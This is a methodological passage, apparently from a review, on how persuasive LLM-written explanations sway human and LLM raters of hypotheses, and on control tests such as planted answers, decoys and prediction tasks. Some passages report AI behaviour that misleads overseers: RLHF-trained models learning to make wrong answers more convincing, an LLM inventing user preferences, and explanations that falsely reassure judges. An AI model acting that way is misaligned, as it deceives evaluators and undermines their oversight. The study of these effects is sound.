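When a hypothesis makes a specialist claim and relevant evidence already exists, experts should have that evidence beside the hypothesis, as the programmers did. At least two experts should judge each hypothesis independently. An LLM can help decide which hypotheses they see first if its ranking has matched theirs on a pilot sample. This LLM should not be the one that wrote the hypotheses.

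Untested scientific mechanisms, such as a new explanation of why a disease progresses, need raters who specialize in that subject, including some with no stake in the theory the explanation supports. These specialists can reject explanations that contradict known facts and say which of the others deserve an experiment. If several of them call an explanation probable, that is a reason to test it sooner, but it remains untested.

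## Experiments on how the explanation sways the rater

Raters often see a hypothesis together with a reason for believing it. To test how that reason affects ratings, researchers keep the claim and the facts the same and change only the explanatory text, so any difference in ratings comes from the text.

### Easy reading and irrelevant neuroscience

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people true and false statements in colours that were easy or hard to read. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that people judged black-on-white statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and yellow-on-white statements true at chance level. The usual explanation is that people take the ease of reading a statement, a form of *processing fluency*, as a sign that it is true.

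Legibility and repetition both make a statement easier to process. Legibility is easy to control because hypotheses on a rating form usually share one font, but repetition is harder to control. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis in which people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, with an effect size *d* of about 0.50 (the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not the *d*′ of signal detection theory). If an LLM proposes the same idea several times in similar words, raters may therefore rate the later versions higher.

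People can also rate a statement higher because of material that has no bearing on whether it is true. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate good and circular explanations of psychological phenomena, each with or without irrelevant neuroscience. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience was irrelevant mainly because it repeated information already in the description of the phenomenon. Laypeople and neuroscience students rated the circular explanations higher when the neuroscience was included, while experts seemed immune, according to Discover's *Critiquing a Classic*.

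Explanations that include neuroscience may appeal to people partly because they are longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people rated psychological explanations and found the longer ones more satisfying. The paper also lists several experiments that reproduced the neuroscience effect with text, and one in which adding a picture of a brain made no further difference.

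Across 60 experiments, adding neuroscience to an explanation has a mild average effect on ratings, but the effect varies a good deal. It is stronger when the same person sees versions with and without neuroscience, and when people rate how satisfying an explanation is rather than how convincing. It doesn't always appear. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) ran an exercise to alert undergraduates to the problem, and the students gave the highest ratings to good explanations without neuroscience. When people rate hypotheses, asking how satisfying an explanation is will probably pick up more of this effect than asking how convincing it is.

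### Arguments for and against the same answer

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested LLM-written arguments on commonsense questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general knowledge, and picked one right and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote one short rationale for each answer and one against it. Five people then rated the answer in each combination of answer and text on a five-point scale (impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely).

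| Mean human rating | No rationale | Supporting | Opposing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, right answers | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong answers | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, right answers | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong answers | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Supporting rationales raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the general ones, but lowered the ratings of right answers by 0.26 and 0.44. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall average rose by only 0.1 on the social questions and not at all on the general ones. A researcher who looked only at the averages would have missed that the gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 on the social questions, and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. Opposing rationales also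 narrowed the gap, because they lowered the ratings of right answers much more than those of wrong ones.

This counts against the idea that people simply go along with fluent text, since the ratings of right answers should then have risen too. People also rejected some arguments outright. One question asked what Quinn, who had just moved to a new house, would want to do next. GPT-4o's defence of the wrong answer, "reload his things", raised the average rating from LLM raters by one point but lowered the human rating by 1.2.

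Arguing for a right answer can make it less believable. Palta and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people expect a speaker to give as much information as the situation requires and no more. If someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", listeners may infer that it is *at most* plausible. One question described a teacher playing an upright piano and explaining a song to students, and the right answer for their location was "music room". GPT-4o's rationale called this answer plausible, and the human rating fell by a point. "Plausible" is also the name of the middle score on the scale, so some raters may have read the word as a suggested score.

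When seventeen LLMs rated the same answers, supporting rationales raised their average ratings of right answers by 0.25 to 0.42 points, depending on the group of models and the questions. The text alone therefore doesn't force ratings down, although LLMs may not draw the same inferences as people do from a speaker's choice of words.

The other result comes from a regression that predicts the change in an answer's rating from its starting rating and the type of rationale. For right answers to the social questions with a supporting rationale, it gives

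change ≈ 0.24 − 0.46 × (starting rating − 3)

An answer that started at the average rating of 4.10 should lose about a quarter of a point, as the right answers did, and one that started below about 3.5 should gain. So supporting rationales lowered the ratings of answers that people already found likely, and correctness affected the change only because right answers usually started high.

Grice's principle would produce this pattern, since "plausible" undersells an answer only if the answer is obvious, but so would a general reluctance to use the top of the scale. The ratings without rationales came from an earlier study with other raters, who may have been more willing to give top ratings. A better test would collect new ratings with and without rationales at the same time, and replace "plausible" in the rationales with "very likely". If underselling causes the drop, the stronger wording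 should remove it.

The comparison between supporting and opposing rationales doesn't depend on the earlier ratings. Wrong answers scored 0.96 and 0.90 points higher with a supporting rationale than with an opposing one, so people responded to the direction of the argument. The questions were on everyday topics, which everyone knows something about. Raters of a new scientific hypothesis often have less knowledge to check a rationale against, and may be easier to persuade.

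### Suggestions without arguments

A model's label can also sway raters when no reasons are given. This effect is called *anchoring*, in which an initial answer pulls later judgements toward it.

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied four policy experts analysing interviews about AI policy in India. The experts assigned each paragraph topics from a list of 20. Each expert worked on one interview alone and on another with GPT-4's topics already marked. Their average agreement with GPT-4's labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.439 when they worked alone and 0.715 when they could see its suggestions.

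The average hides large differences between the experts. One went from 0.29 to 0.84 and another only from 0.60 to 0.62, although the second worked nearly four times as fast with suggestions. Each expert had a different interview in each condition, so some of these differences may come from the interviews.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the model's suggestions anchored the experts. A more charitable reading is that the model pointed out topics the experts had missed. The study can't fully separate these explanations because only one expert coded each interview without help, so we don't know how closely two unaided experts would have agreed. But experts working alone chose only 44% of the topics that the model assigned, whereas those who saw the model's choices ended up with 71%. The assisted experts seem to have accepted many topics they would not have chosen themselves.

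An earlier stage of the study suggests that experts who start from a model's list may leave topics out. Two experts listed 27 topics from scratch. The other two started from the model's list and ended with 12 topics, most of which came from the model. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, which included five topics the model had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Each team had only two people, so personal style could explain part of the difference.

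A smaller check by Langner, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, had a less worrying result. An LLM marked which of 24 emotions and other qualities, such as "angry" or "trustworthy", applied to Polish texts. Two annotators corrected the labels for 40 text fragments, and matched each other and the model between 70% and 80% of the time. The researchers then hid the model's labels and asked the annotators to assign their own. Agreement fell only slightly (the paper doesn't give the figure), and the work took about 50% longer. The researchers went back to showing the labels for another 160 fragments.

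This shortcut is reasonable if the drop really was slight, but two annotators and 40 fragments are weak evidence that it was. The shortcut also affects how to interpret the agreement that the paper later reports as evidence of the model's quality. On a measure that ignores labels both sides leave blank, the annotators' agreement with the model was 0.82 and 0.80, and their agreement with each other was 0.79. People who start from the model's labels and change only what looks wrong would tend to produce figures like these.

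The results may differ from those with the policy experts because the tasks differ. Most readers can quickly judge unaided whether a text is angry, but choosing among 20 overlapping policy topics leaves more room for a suggestion to determine the answer. Judging hypotheses is closer to choosing policy topics. The model's confidence score or a tick from an LLM judge gives the rater an anchor, which is a reason to collect the rater's own answer before showing either.

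### Longer explanations and invented preferences

People also seem to like longer explanations of film recommendations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) had 216 people each rate eight LLM-written explanations of why a system had recommended a film. The questions included whether the explanation was satisfying and whether it made the system more transparent. Ratings rose with word count, with a rank correlation of 0.458 for people and 0.506 for LLM raters.

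The study didn't randomize explanation length, so the correlation doesn't show that extra words caused the higher ratings. The shortest explanations, which averaged about 28 words, had the lowest ratings. They came from a condition in which the LLM saw only the path the system had followed, such as a genre shared by two films. People may have rated these explanations low more because they contained little information than because they were short.

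Harder text also received higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.307 between ratings and a standard reading-ease score. This goes against a simple fluency account, in which easier text should get higher ratings. Dense text may look more thorough, or long explanations may have been harder to read.

In the experiment by Palta and colleagues, the length of the rationale made almost no difference. For human raters, ten more words were associated with a change of less than 0.05 points in how far the rating moved. But the rationales were limited to two sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about the difference between one line and a paragraph.

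More seriously, raters gave the highest scores to explanations that the LLM wrote without a viewing history or any information about how the system had chosen the film. The LLM had been told to write for an ordinary viewer and make the system transparent, and when it lacked a user's preferences, it invented them. These explanations averaged 3.63 out of 5, slightly above the 3.49 for two conditions that used real viewing histories but not the system's actual path. The short, accurate explanations based on that path averaged only 3.12.

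The raters judged recommendations made for someone else, and Wardatzky and colleagues think people might spot invented preferences more easily when the recommendations are for them. Still, raters agreed most with the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations (3.78 on average). Raters' belief that an explanation helps them find errors is evidently not a reliable sign that it does.

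### More reliance, same accuracy

A useful explanation makes people agree with the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations have this effect. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation of the prediction. After each of 20 cases, participants learned whether their choice had been correct.

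The explanations made no clear difference to accuracy, but they did change how often people followed the model. The neutral explanation increased reliance most clearly compared with the prediction alone. The persuasive version had a weaker effect, and reliance tapered off with the extreme version. Marusich and colleagues then split the cases by whether the model was right. Reliance on wrong predictions had risen as much as reliance on correct ones, and in some conditions more. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating, but it would explain why people did not become more accurate by following a mostly accurate model more often.

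Such explanations would raise both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as acquiescence does, but the cause would be the text rather than the rater's tendency to agree.

**Feedback.** People in that experiment received feedback after every case and still followed wrong predictions. But feedback helped a great deal in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. One version of the LLM had a record of always being right, and another of always being wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable version persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two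 versions as equally persuasive.

The two experiments are consistent if people mainly learn from feedback whether to trust a source. Feedback can show them that an assistant is always wrong, but not which of a fairly accurate model's predictions are wrong. Hypothesis raters usually don't get even that feedback, because nobody yet knows which hypotheses are true.

Jones and colleagues also found that true positions were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

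Training a model on human approval may strengthen the effect. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this could make a model's wrong answers more convincing to evaluators without making it better at the task.

### LLM judges have the same weakness

Using an LLM judge doesn't avoid the problem. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The explanations came from two LLMs that had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same LLMs then stood in for readers without technical training. In four experiments, they estimated how wrong a forecast was or predicted how it would change if the inputs changed.

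The explanations did not clearly improve accuracy in any of the four experiments. In one, readers were right 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with the correct explanation and 45.8% with an explanation written for a different week. Their confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90, respectively. The explanation for the wrong week therefore raised confidence almost as much as the correct one, though both increases were small. The experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit to accuracy, and three of the four differences were in that direction.

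In a fifth experiment, the researchers made the forecasts misleading by altering the record of past consumption, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. Readers classified each forecast as reliable or unreliable. They caught 30% of the misleading forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. The explanations described the corrupted data as if it made sense.

Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. If "reliable" counts as a yes, the explanations raised the hit rate from 0.95 to 0.98 and the false-alarm rate from 0.70 to 0.85. By the formulas given earlier, *d*′ fell only from 1.12 to 1.09, while *c* moved from −1.08 to −1.58. The explanations mainly made readers more willing to say yes, though these values are imprecise because the hit rate is so close to 1.

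*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) measured the same shift directly in a larger experiment on 14 models that can read images as well as text. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The pictures included medical scans and charts. The experiment varied only the explanation beside the answer.

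| Explanation | Right answers accepted (*H*) | Wrong answers accepted (*F*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. On average, *c* moved about 0.4 towards acceptance, with no clear change in *d*′. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because the judges also accepted more right answers, so an evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the increase in accepted wrong answers.

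Judges that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time when it came with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time when it came with generic text that could have accompanied any answer. An explanation borrowed from a different question made judges reject more answers, both right and wrong. In the electricity experiment, by contrast, mismatched text went almost unnoticed, perhaps because descriptions of different weeks' electricity use are similar, while a description of the wrong picture is easy to spot.

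Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On 70 easy questions, they answered correctly 93% of the time when asked directly. They rejected deliberately wrong answers 84% of the time without an explanation, but 77% of the time with a persuasive one. The effect was largest for the open-source judges, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations. On a separate set of pictures, however, explanations made Luna reject fewer wrong answers.

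When the researchers merged the answer and its explanation into one passage, the average rating of wrong answers rose by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate. LLM-written hypotheses also often merge the claim and the reason for it into a single sentence.

Removing hypotheses that sound pushy may not protect a study. Cai and colleagues tested 41 persuasion techniques, from threats to dense factual detail, and had three LLMs rate how much persuasive rhetoric each one produced. These ratings did not correlate with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers (correlation 0.00). Threats scored highest for rhetoric and cut rejection by 15.2 points in one version of the test, while dense detail scored lowest and cut it by 14.4.

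The techniques' average rhetoric scores covered only about one point of a five-point scale, so a wider range might have revealed a relationship between rhetoric and harm. But plain justifications, which scored lower than all 41 techniques, did just as much harm on average. The people in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues likewise relied on the model most when its explanation was neutral. Asking an LLM to state its hypotheses in a sober tone would therefore not remove the main influence on raters, which is being given a specific and believable reason to agree.

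## Prediction tests, planted answers and decoys

A believable reason can raise people's endorsement of a hypothesis whether it is true or false, so ratings alone cannot show whether raters were right to be convinced. Researchers can test this by building a known answer into the study. They might plant a pattern in the data and check whether a method finds it, ask people to use a hypothesis to predict something already on record, or mix false hypotheses with the real ones.

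### Planting the answer

The hypotheses about headlines discussed earlier came from HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues built around a *sparse autoencoder*. This small neural network rewrites a numerical summary of a text as a set of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The limit pushes each feature towards one recognisable theme, such as surprise. A regression then picks the features that best predict the outcome. Finally, an LLM compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly and describes the difference in a phrase, which becomes the hypothesis.

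The LLM's wording may fit the feature badly. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts that have a property and texts that lack it. The researchers prove that

*S*(wording) ≥ *S*(feature) − *δ*

*δ* = (1 − the lower of precision and recall)/*q*

Precision is how often the feature is active when a text fits the wording, and recall is how often a text fits the wording when the feature is active. The divisor *q* is the share of texts that don't fit the wording or the share on which the feature is inactive, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature is active on 10% of texts and has an *S* of 0.30. If precision and recall are both 0.90, *δ* is about 0.11, and the hypothesis must have an *S* of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.70, *δ* is 0.33, and the formula no longer guarantees an *S* above zero. The hypothesis about surprise had an *S* of only 0.16,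 so for effects of this size the wording itself still has to be tested on new data.

The wording of a description can greatly affect how well it predicts. For each of 20 features of restaurant reviews, the researchers had an LLM write ten descriptions and compared the best-fitting one with the worst. The best-fitting description predicted star ratings better for 17 of the 20 features. For one feature, the best description mentioned disputes over bills or refunds and explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the worst mentioned the restaurant's attempts to respond to complaints and explained 0.3%. A rater could not tell from the wording alone which of the two predicted better.

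In the main test, each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets: headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. On held-out data, 45 of the 60 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs were statistically significant, compared with 24, 23 and 20 for three other methods. The researchers put all 20 hypotheses for a dataset into one regression, so each had to add predictive information that the others lacked. A true hypothesis could therefore fail because it duplicated another. A hypothesis could also pass even if it predicted very little on its own. For example, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was a significant predictor of a speaker's party, but speeches that fitted it were only one percentage point more likely to come from a Republican.

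On real data, nobody has a complete list of the true hypotheses. The researchers therefore also made datasets for which they did. In one, they took about 12,000 Wikipedia articles and labelled each one positive if it belonged to any of five chosen topics. The method saw the articles and labels but not the topics, and had to propose five hypotheses:

| Planted topic | Hypothesis | LLM's comparison of the wording | F1 |
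|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes of *The Simpsons* | Episodes of *The Simpsons* | Same | 0.92 |
| Roads in the north-eastern United States | A New York State Route | Related | 0.71 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | Hurricanes or tropical storms | Same | 0.52 |
| Musicians, groups and composers | A rock band or musical act | Related | 0.39 |
| Battles since 1800 | A historical battle | Related | 0.36 |

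F1 combines precision and recall, and it is 1 when a hypothesis picks out exactly the articles in the planted topic. The LLM that compared the wordings classified the storm hypothesis as the same as the planted topic, although the two picked out quite different sets of articles. It labeled the New York hypothesis as only related, although that one fitted better. People comparing two short phrases could easily make the same mistakes, so it is safer to score a hypothesis by the cases it picks out than by how similar its wording is to the answer.

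In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) planted known answers by making pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature tracks that attribute, its activity should change between the two images.

Planted answers have limits. Wikipedia topics are easier to spot than most patterns researchers care about, and if a method finds a real pattern that nobody planted, the scoring counts it as an error. Both studies used planted answers to score methods rather than people, but the same datasets could test raters. A panel could judge a mixture of hypotheses that match a planted topic and hypotheses that don't, and researchers could calculate its hit rate and false-alarm rate exactly.

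### When every hypothesis passes

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to generate hypotheses about what people prefer when they choose between two chatbot responses. Developers use these choices to train models. On the site LMArena, for example, responses with headings, lists and bold text won more often, and responses that refused the user's request won much less often.

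Three machine learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 of these features. They answered almost the same two yes-or-no questions, on helpfulness and interpretability, as the social scientists who rated the hypotheses from HypotheSAEs. A feature that helped "only a little" counted as unhelpful. By the median rating, 41 features were helpful and all 47 were interpretable.

A perfect score can't distinguish better features from worse ones, and it was likely here because of how the descriptions were selected. They had already passed a test of whether they matched their features' behaviour on new pairs. The researchers then took the ten strongest predictors from each of five datasets and dropped the three that were not significant alongside the others, so the raters saw no descriptions that had failed these tests. If the raters had also judged 47 descriptions that failed, the perfect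 score would mean very little if they found 45 of those interpretable, but would be strong evidence that they could recognise a good description if they accepted only ten. The researchers described the exercise as a basic "sniff test".

Another check in the same paper includes the control that the ratings lack. In one dataset, some annotators wrote why they preferred a response, and the method never used these explanations. For 5,000 pairs of responses, GPT-5 judged whether the annotator's reason matched any of the four features active for that pair. For example, one annotator liked a response about a bicycle tour because its list format made the route easier to read, and an active feature was "presents information as an itemized list".

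At least one active feature matched in 60.4% of cases. A vague feature can match almost any reason, so this rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. The same comparison with four random inactive features produced a match in 33.3% of cases. If lucky matches are equally common for active features, the share of explanations with a real match is about (0.604 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 41%. This estimate is much better evidence than the 47 out of 47 result, although the figure is lower.

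The random features may have been too easy to reject. The two responses differ little on an inactive feature, so it will often be unrelated to the annotator's reason. Features from another pair of responses to a similar question would be harder to reject. The researchers also acknowledge that people are poor at explaining their choices, so a match shows that a feature captures what an annotator noticed, which may not be what decided the choice.

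### High ratings and little predictive value

The clearest comparison of ratings with a prediction test comes from *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Yan, Yu and colleagues. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and betray each other. They then looked for hypotheses about how its play changed over 25 rounds of training.

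The hypotheses came from three sources. For the first, an LLM summarized each game, then condensed those summaries for each round, and another LLM proposed trends. The second was single sparse autoencoder features whose activity rose or fell during training. For the third, an LLM grouped related features into themes, such as "adopting an imperial persona".

Three developers of the Diplomacy training system rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each one came from. They saw three examples with each hypothesis and answered nearly the same "helpful" and "interpretable" questions as the raters of chatbot preferences.

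The researchers then tested whether the hypotheses helped distinguish early play from late play. An LLM judge saw two excerpts of 250 tokens (a little under 200 words), one from the first five rounds and one from the last five, and said which came later. It answered once without a hypothesis and once with it. Three LLMs served as judges. McNemar's test for significance uses only the answers that the hypothesis changed. For example, if a hypothesis corrected 20 answers and made 8 others wrong, the p-value would be the probability that 28 coin tosses split at least that unevenly, about 4%.

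| Source of hypotheses | Mean "helpful" rating | Mean "interpretable" rating | Significantly helped the LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The experts' ratings partly matched the prediction test, since experts preferred grouped features to single ones and grouped features also scored better on the test. But the experts gave their highest ratings to the LLM summaries, which scored worst on the test.

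The study didn't ask the experts whether the hypotheses were true, so it doesn't show that fluent summaries fooled them. For example, one summary hypothesis was that the model increasingly proposed peace just before attacking. A developer would want to explore that further even if it had only a modest chance of being right, because it would matter a great deal if true.

The test also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because each excerpt was about 200 words, or about 0.5% of a full game record of about 50,000 tokens. One hypothesis was that the model became less likely to be eliminated early. Counting eliminations in each round of training would test this directly, but a reader can't learn much about it from a short stretch of negotiation. Yan and colleagues recognise that short excerpts are a bigger disadvantage for hypotheses about long-range behaviour.

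Even the count of 3 in 14 is weaker evidence against the hypotheses than it seems. The hypothesis about proposing pacts while secretly planning aggression raised the judges' accuracy by 26.7 percentage points but had a *p*-value of 0.65. A gain that large over the stated 50 pairs of excerpts should give a *p*-value of about 0.1 at most. Either the test used fewer pairs for this hypothesis or the researchers adjusted the *p*-values. In either case, a non-significant result doesn't show that a hypothesis failed to help the judges. The summaries raised accuracy by 8.3 points on average, about the same as the 8.0 for single features, although the share that reached significance was twice as large for single features.

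### Excerpts that make a hypothesis right

A more serious problem is that the choice of excerpts could make the feature-based hypotheses look better than they are. Suppose a hypothesis is that references to Napoleon increase with training. The researchers paired a late excerpt in which the Napoleon feature was active with a random early excerpt. A judge who follows the hypothesis picks the excerpt with Napoleon in it and is almost certain to be right.

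This would happen even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose Napoleon appears in 2% of excerpts throughout training. The late excerpt always mentions him, because the researchers selected it for that, and the random early one does so 2% of the time. A judge who follows the hypothesis, and guesses when both excerpts mention him, is right 99% of the time. If the hypothesis were instead that references to Napoleon *decrease*, the researchers would select an early excerpt that mentions him and a random late one. The judge would again be right 99% of the time, so the test does not measure whether either hypothesis is true.

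The actual features were probably not as bad as this example. They were selected because their activity had risen or fallen over the training run, so most of the trends were likely to be real in that run, but the test could not have detected a false one.

The researchers checked for this problem by drawing both excerpts at random. The average gain was 8.3 points for the LLM summaries, the same as before, and 7.0 for single features, down from 8.0. They concluded that the sampling made little difference. This is partly reassuring, but they reported only averages and left out the grouped features, whose 90% success rate most needs checking.

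The size of the random-sampling gain is also puzzling. If Napoleon appeared in 2% of early excerpts and 6% of late ones, a judge who followed the hypothesis on random pairs would be right only 52% of the time, because most pairs would not mention him. Detecting such a small gain would take several hundred pairs. The average gain of 7 or 8 points suggests that the hypotheses led judges to notice something more widespread than the feature itself, perhaps a generally bolder tone in later games.

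The judges' agreement doesn't settle the matter either. Without a hypothesis, the three LLMs agreed barely more than expected by chance (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, was 0.04). With a hypothesis, kappa rose to 0.61, and when all three agreed they were right 97% of the time. Yan and colleagues took this as a sign of a real shared signal. But judges who follow the same instruction will agree, and they will also be right when the excerpts are chosen to fit it.

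### The same test with people

In a second study, 32 volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 of the hypotheses. Each person judged five pairs of excerpts without help and then the same five pairs with hypotheses. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 52. The largest gain came with a hypothesis that the model increasingly marked out territory as "mine" and "yours". Seven of the 12 hypotheses based on features raised accuracy, but only one of the six from LLM summaries did. The simple average over all 18 was a gain of less than one point.

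These figures are very imprecise. About half of the answers were given without a hypothesis, which leaves roughly eight answers for each hypothesis. If everyone had guessed, the accuracies would have had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The actual standard deviation was 29 points, so some of the differences are probably real, but it is unclear which. The researchers say they compared answers on the same excerpts with and without each hypothesis, but they measured every published gain or loss from a single baseline of about 48%. A hypothesis could therefore look useful just because its five pairs were easy. Participants also always answered without a hypothesis first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

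Three of the 18 hypotheses described something that *decreased* with training, and people who saw them were right 25%, 20% and 0% of the time. People given a useless hypothesis should be right about half the time by guessing, so accuracy this low suggests that they consistently chose the wrong excerpt. They may have assumed that the excerpt showing the behaviour was the later one, forgetting that the behaviour was supposed to fade. If so, the hypotheses were informative, but describing a decrease made them confusing. Two of the three were LLM summaries, so this could partly explain why LLM summaries did poorly.

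A better version of this study would use more excerpts per hypothesis, draw some at random, and give each person different pairs in the two conditions. It would also show some people the reverse of each hypothesis. If the original and the reverse both raised accuracy, the improvement would be due to the excerpts.

### Predicting what a model will do

Prediction tests have a longer history in research on explaining AI models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its behaviour. Few of the explanation methods they tried clearly improved people's predictions. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

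Yanda Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to explanations that LLMs write about their own answers, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model says that eagles can fly and gives as its reason that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not the answer about penguins is correct. Chen and colleagues measured this property, the counterfactual simulatability mentioned earlier, in two parts:

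- *Precision* is the share of new questions on which the model answers as the explanation led the reader to expect, among the questions where the explanation supports any expectation.
- *Generality* is how varied those questions are.

Both are necessary, because an explanation that applies only to a reworded version of the original question can have perfect precision and still teach the reader almost nothing.

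The explanations that Chen and colleagues tested, including GPT-4's, had low precision, and their precision did not correlate with how plausible people found them. The researchers concluded that training models for human approval might not make explanations more informative. In 2025, Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method from yes/no questions to longer answers. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions. Limpijankit's team suspected that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. For example, a reader can apply the explanation "I put the main event first" to a new article, but one medical recommendation may reveal little about the next.

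Researchers also use prediction tests to check descriptions of features inside a neural network. A person or an LLM reads a feature's description and predicts whether the feature will be active on a new text. In *C²R* (2026), which presents a method for training sparse autoencoders, three people each made 450 such predictions. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and scores based on its predictions correlated with scores based on theirs at 0.74. The researchers concluded that the model could stand in for people. The correlation is probably the better guide, because raters who nearly always predict "inactive" will often match without much skill. Unlike in most rating studies, researchers can score each prediction as right or wrong without relying on agreement, because the network's actual activity is on record.

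A hypothesis may also help people with a practical task. Haokun Liu and colleagues tested this in *Literature Meets Data* (2024) by asking people to spot deceptive reviews and AI-generated text. LLM-written hypotheses about how to recognize such texts improved their accuracy by about 7% for deceptive reviews and 14% for AI-generated text.

In the experiments described earlier, by contrast, explanations made people follow a model more often without making them more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that those explanations argued for a particular answer. A hypothesis such as "deceptive reviews give fewer concrete details" doesn't tell the reader which review is fake, so the reader still has to examine the text. But any list of things to look for might make people read more carefully. Comparing real hypotheses with equally detailed false ones would show how much of the gain depends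 on the hypotheses being true.

### Three sources of decoys

The Diplomacy study also contains an experiment that needed decoys. Yan and colleagues added ten behaviours suggested by their hypotheses, with three example messages for each, to the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game. Its average score rose 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The comparison model received no extra text, so the gain might come from the hypotheses, from the 30 sample messages, or from any long instruction to negotiate boldly. A fair control would have added ten false behaviours with 30 equally good messages. The evidence for a gain is also weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.006 implies. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the means and spreads give a *p*-value just above 0.05 for the stated ten games per condition.

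Random features are the simplest source of decoys, and the check against annotators' explanations used them. They show how often a match or an endorsement happens by chance. However, a random statement about headlines may be true, so the researcher has to test it on data before calling it a decoy.

Reversing a true hypothesis avoids much of this uncertainty, because if questions to the reader reduce clicks, the claim that they increase clicks must be false. The reversed claim has the same subject and nearly the same words, so raters can't easily reject it on style. Reversal works well for headlines, where both directions sound reasonable. For restaurant reviews, it produces claims such as "reviews that mention food poisoning give higher ratings". Nobody would endorse these, so rejecting them doesn't show whether a panel can judge difficult cases.

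With **mismatched evidence**, raters see the original hypothesis paired with evidence taken from elsewhere. For example, the hypothesis about surprise might appear beside headlines that illustrate a different pattern. *HypoKG* (September 2026) used this approach with LLM judges, shuffling the evidence paths behind hypotheses and recording how far the judges' scores fell.

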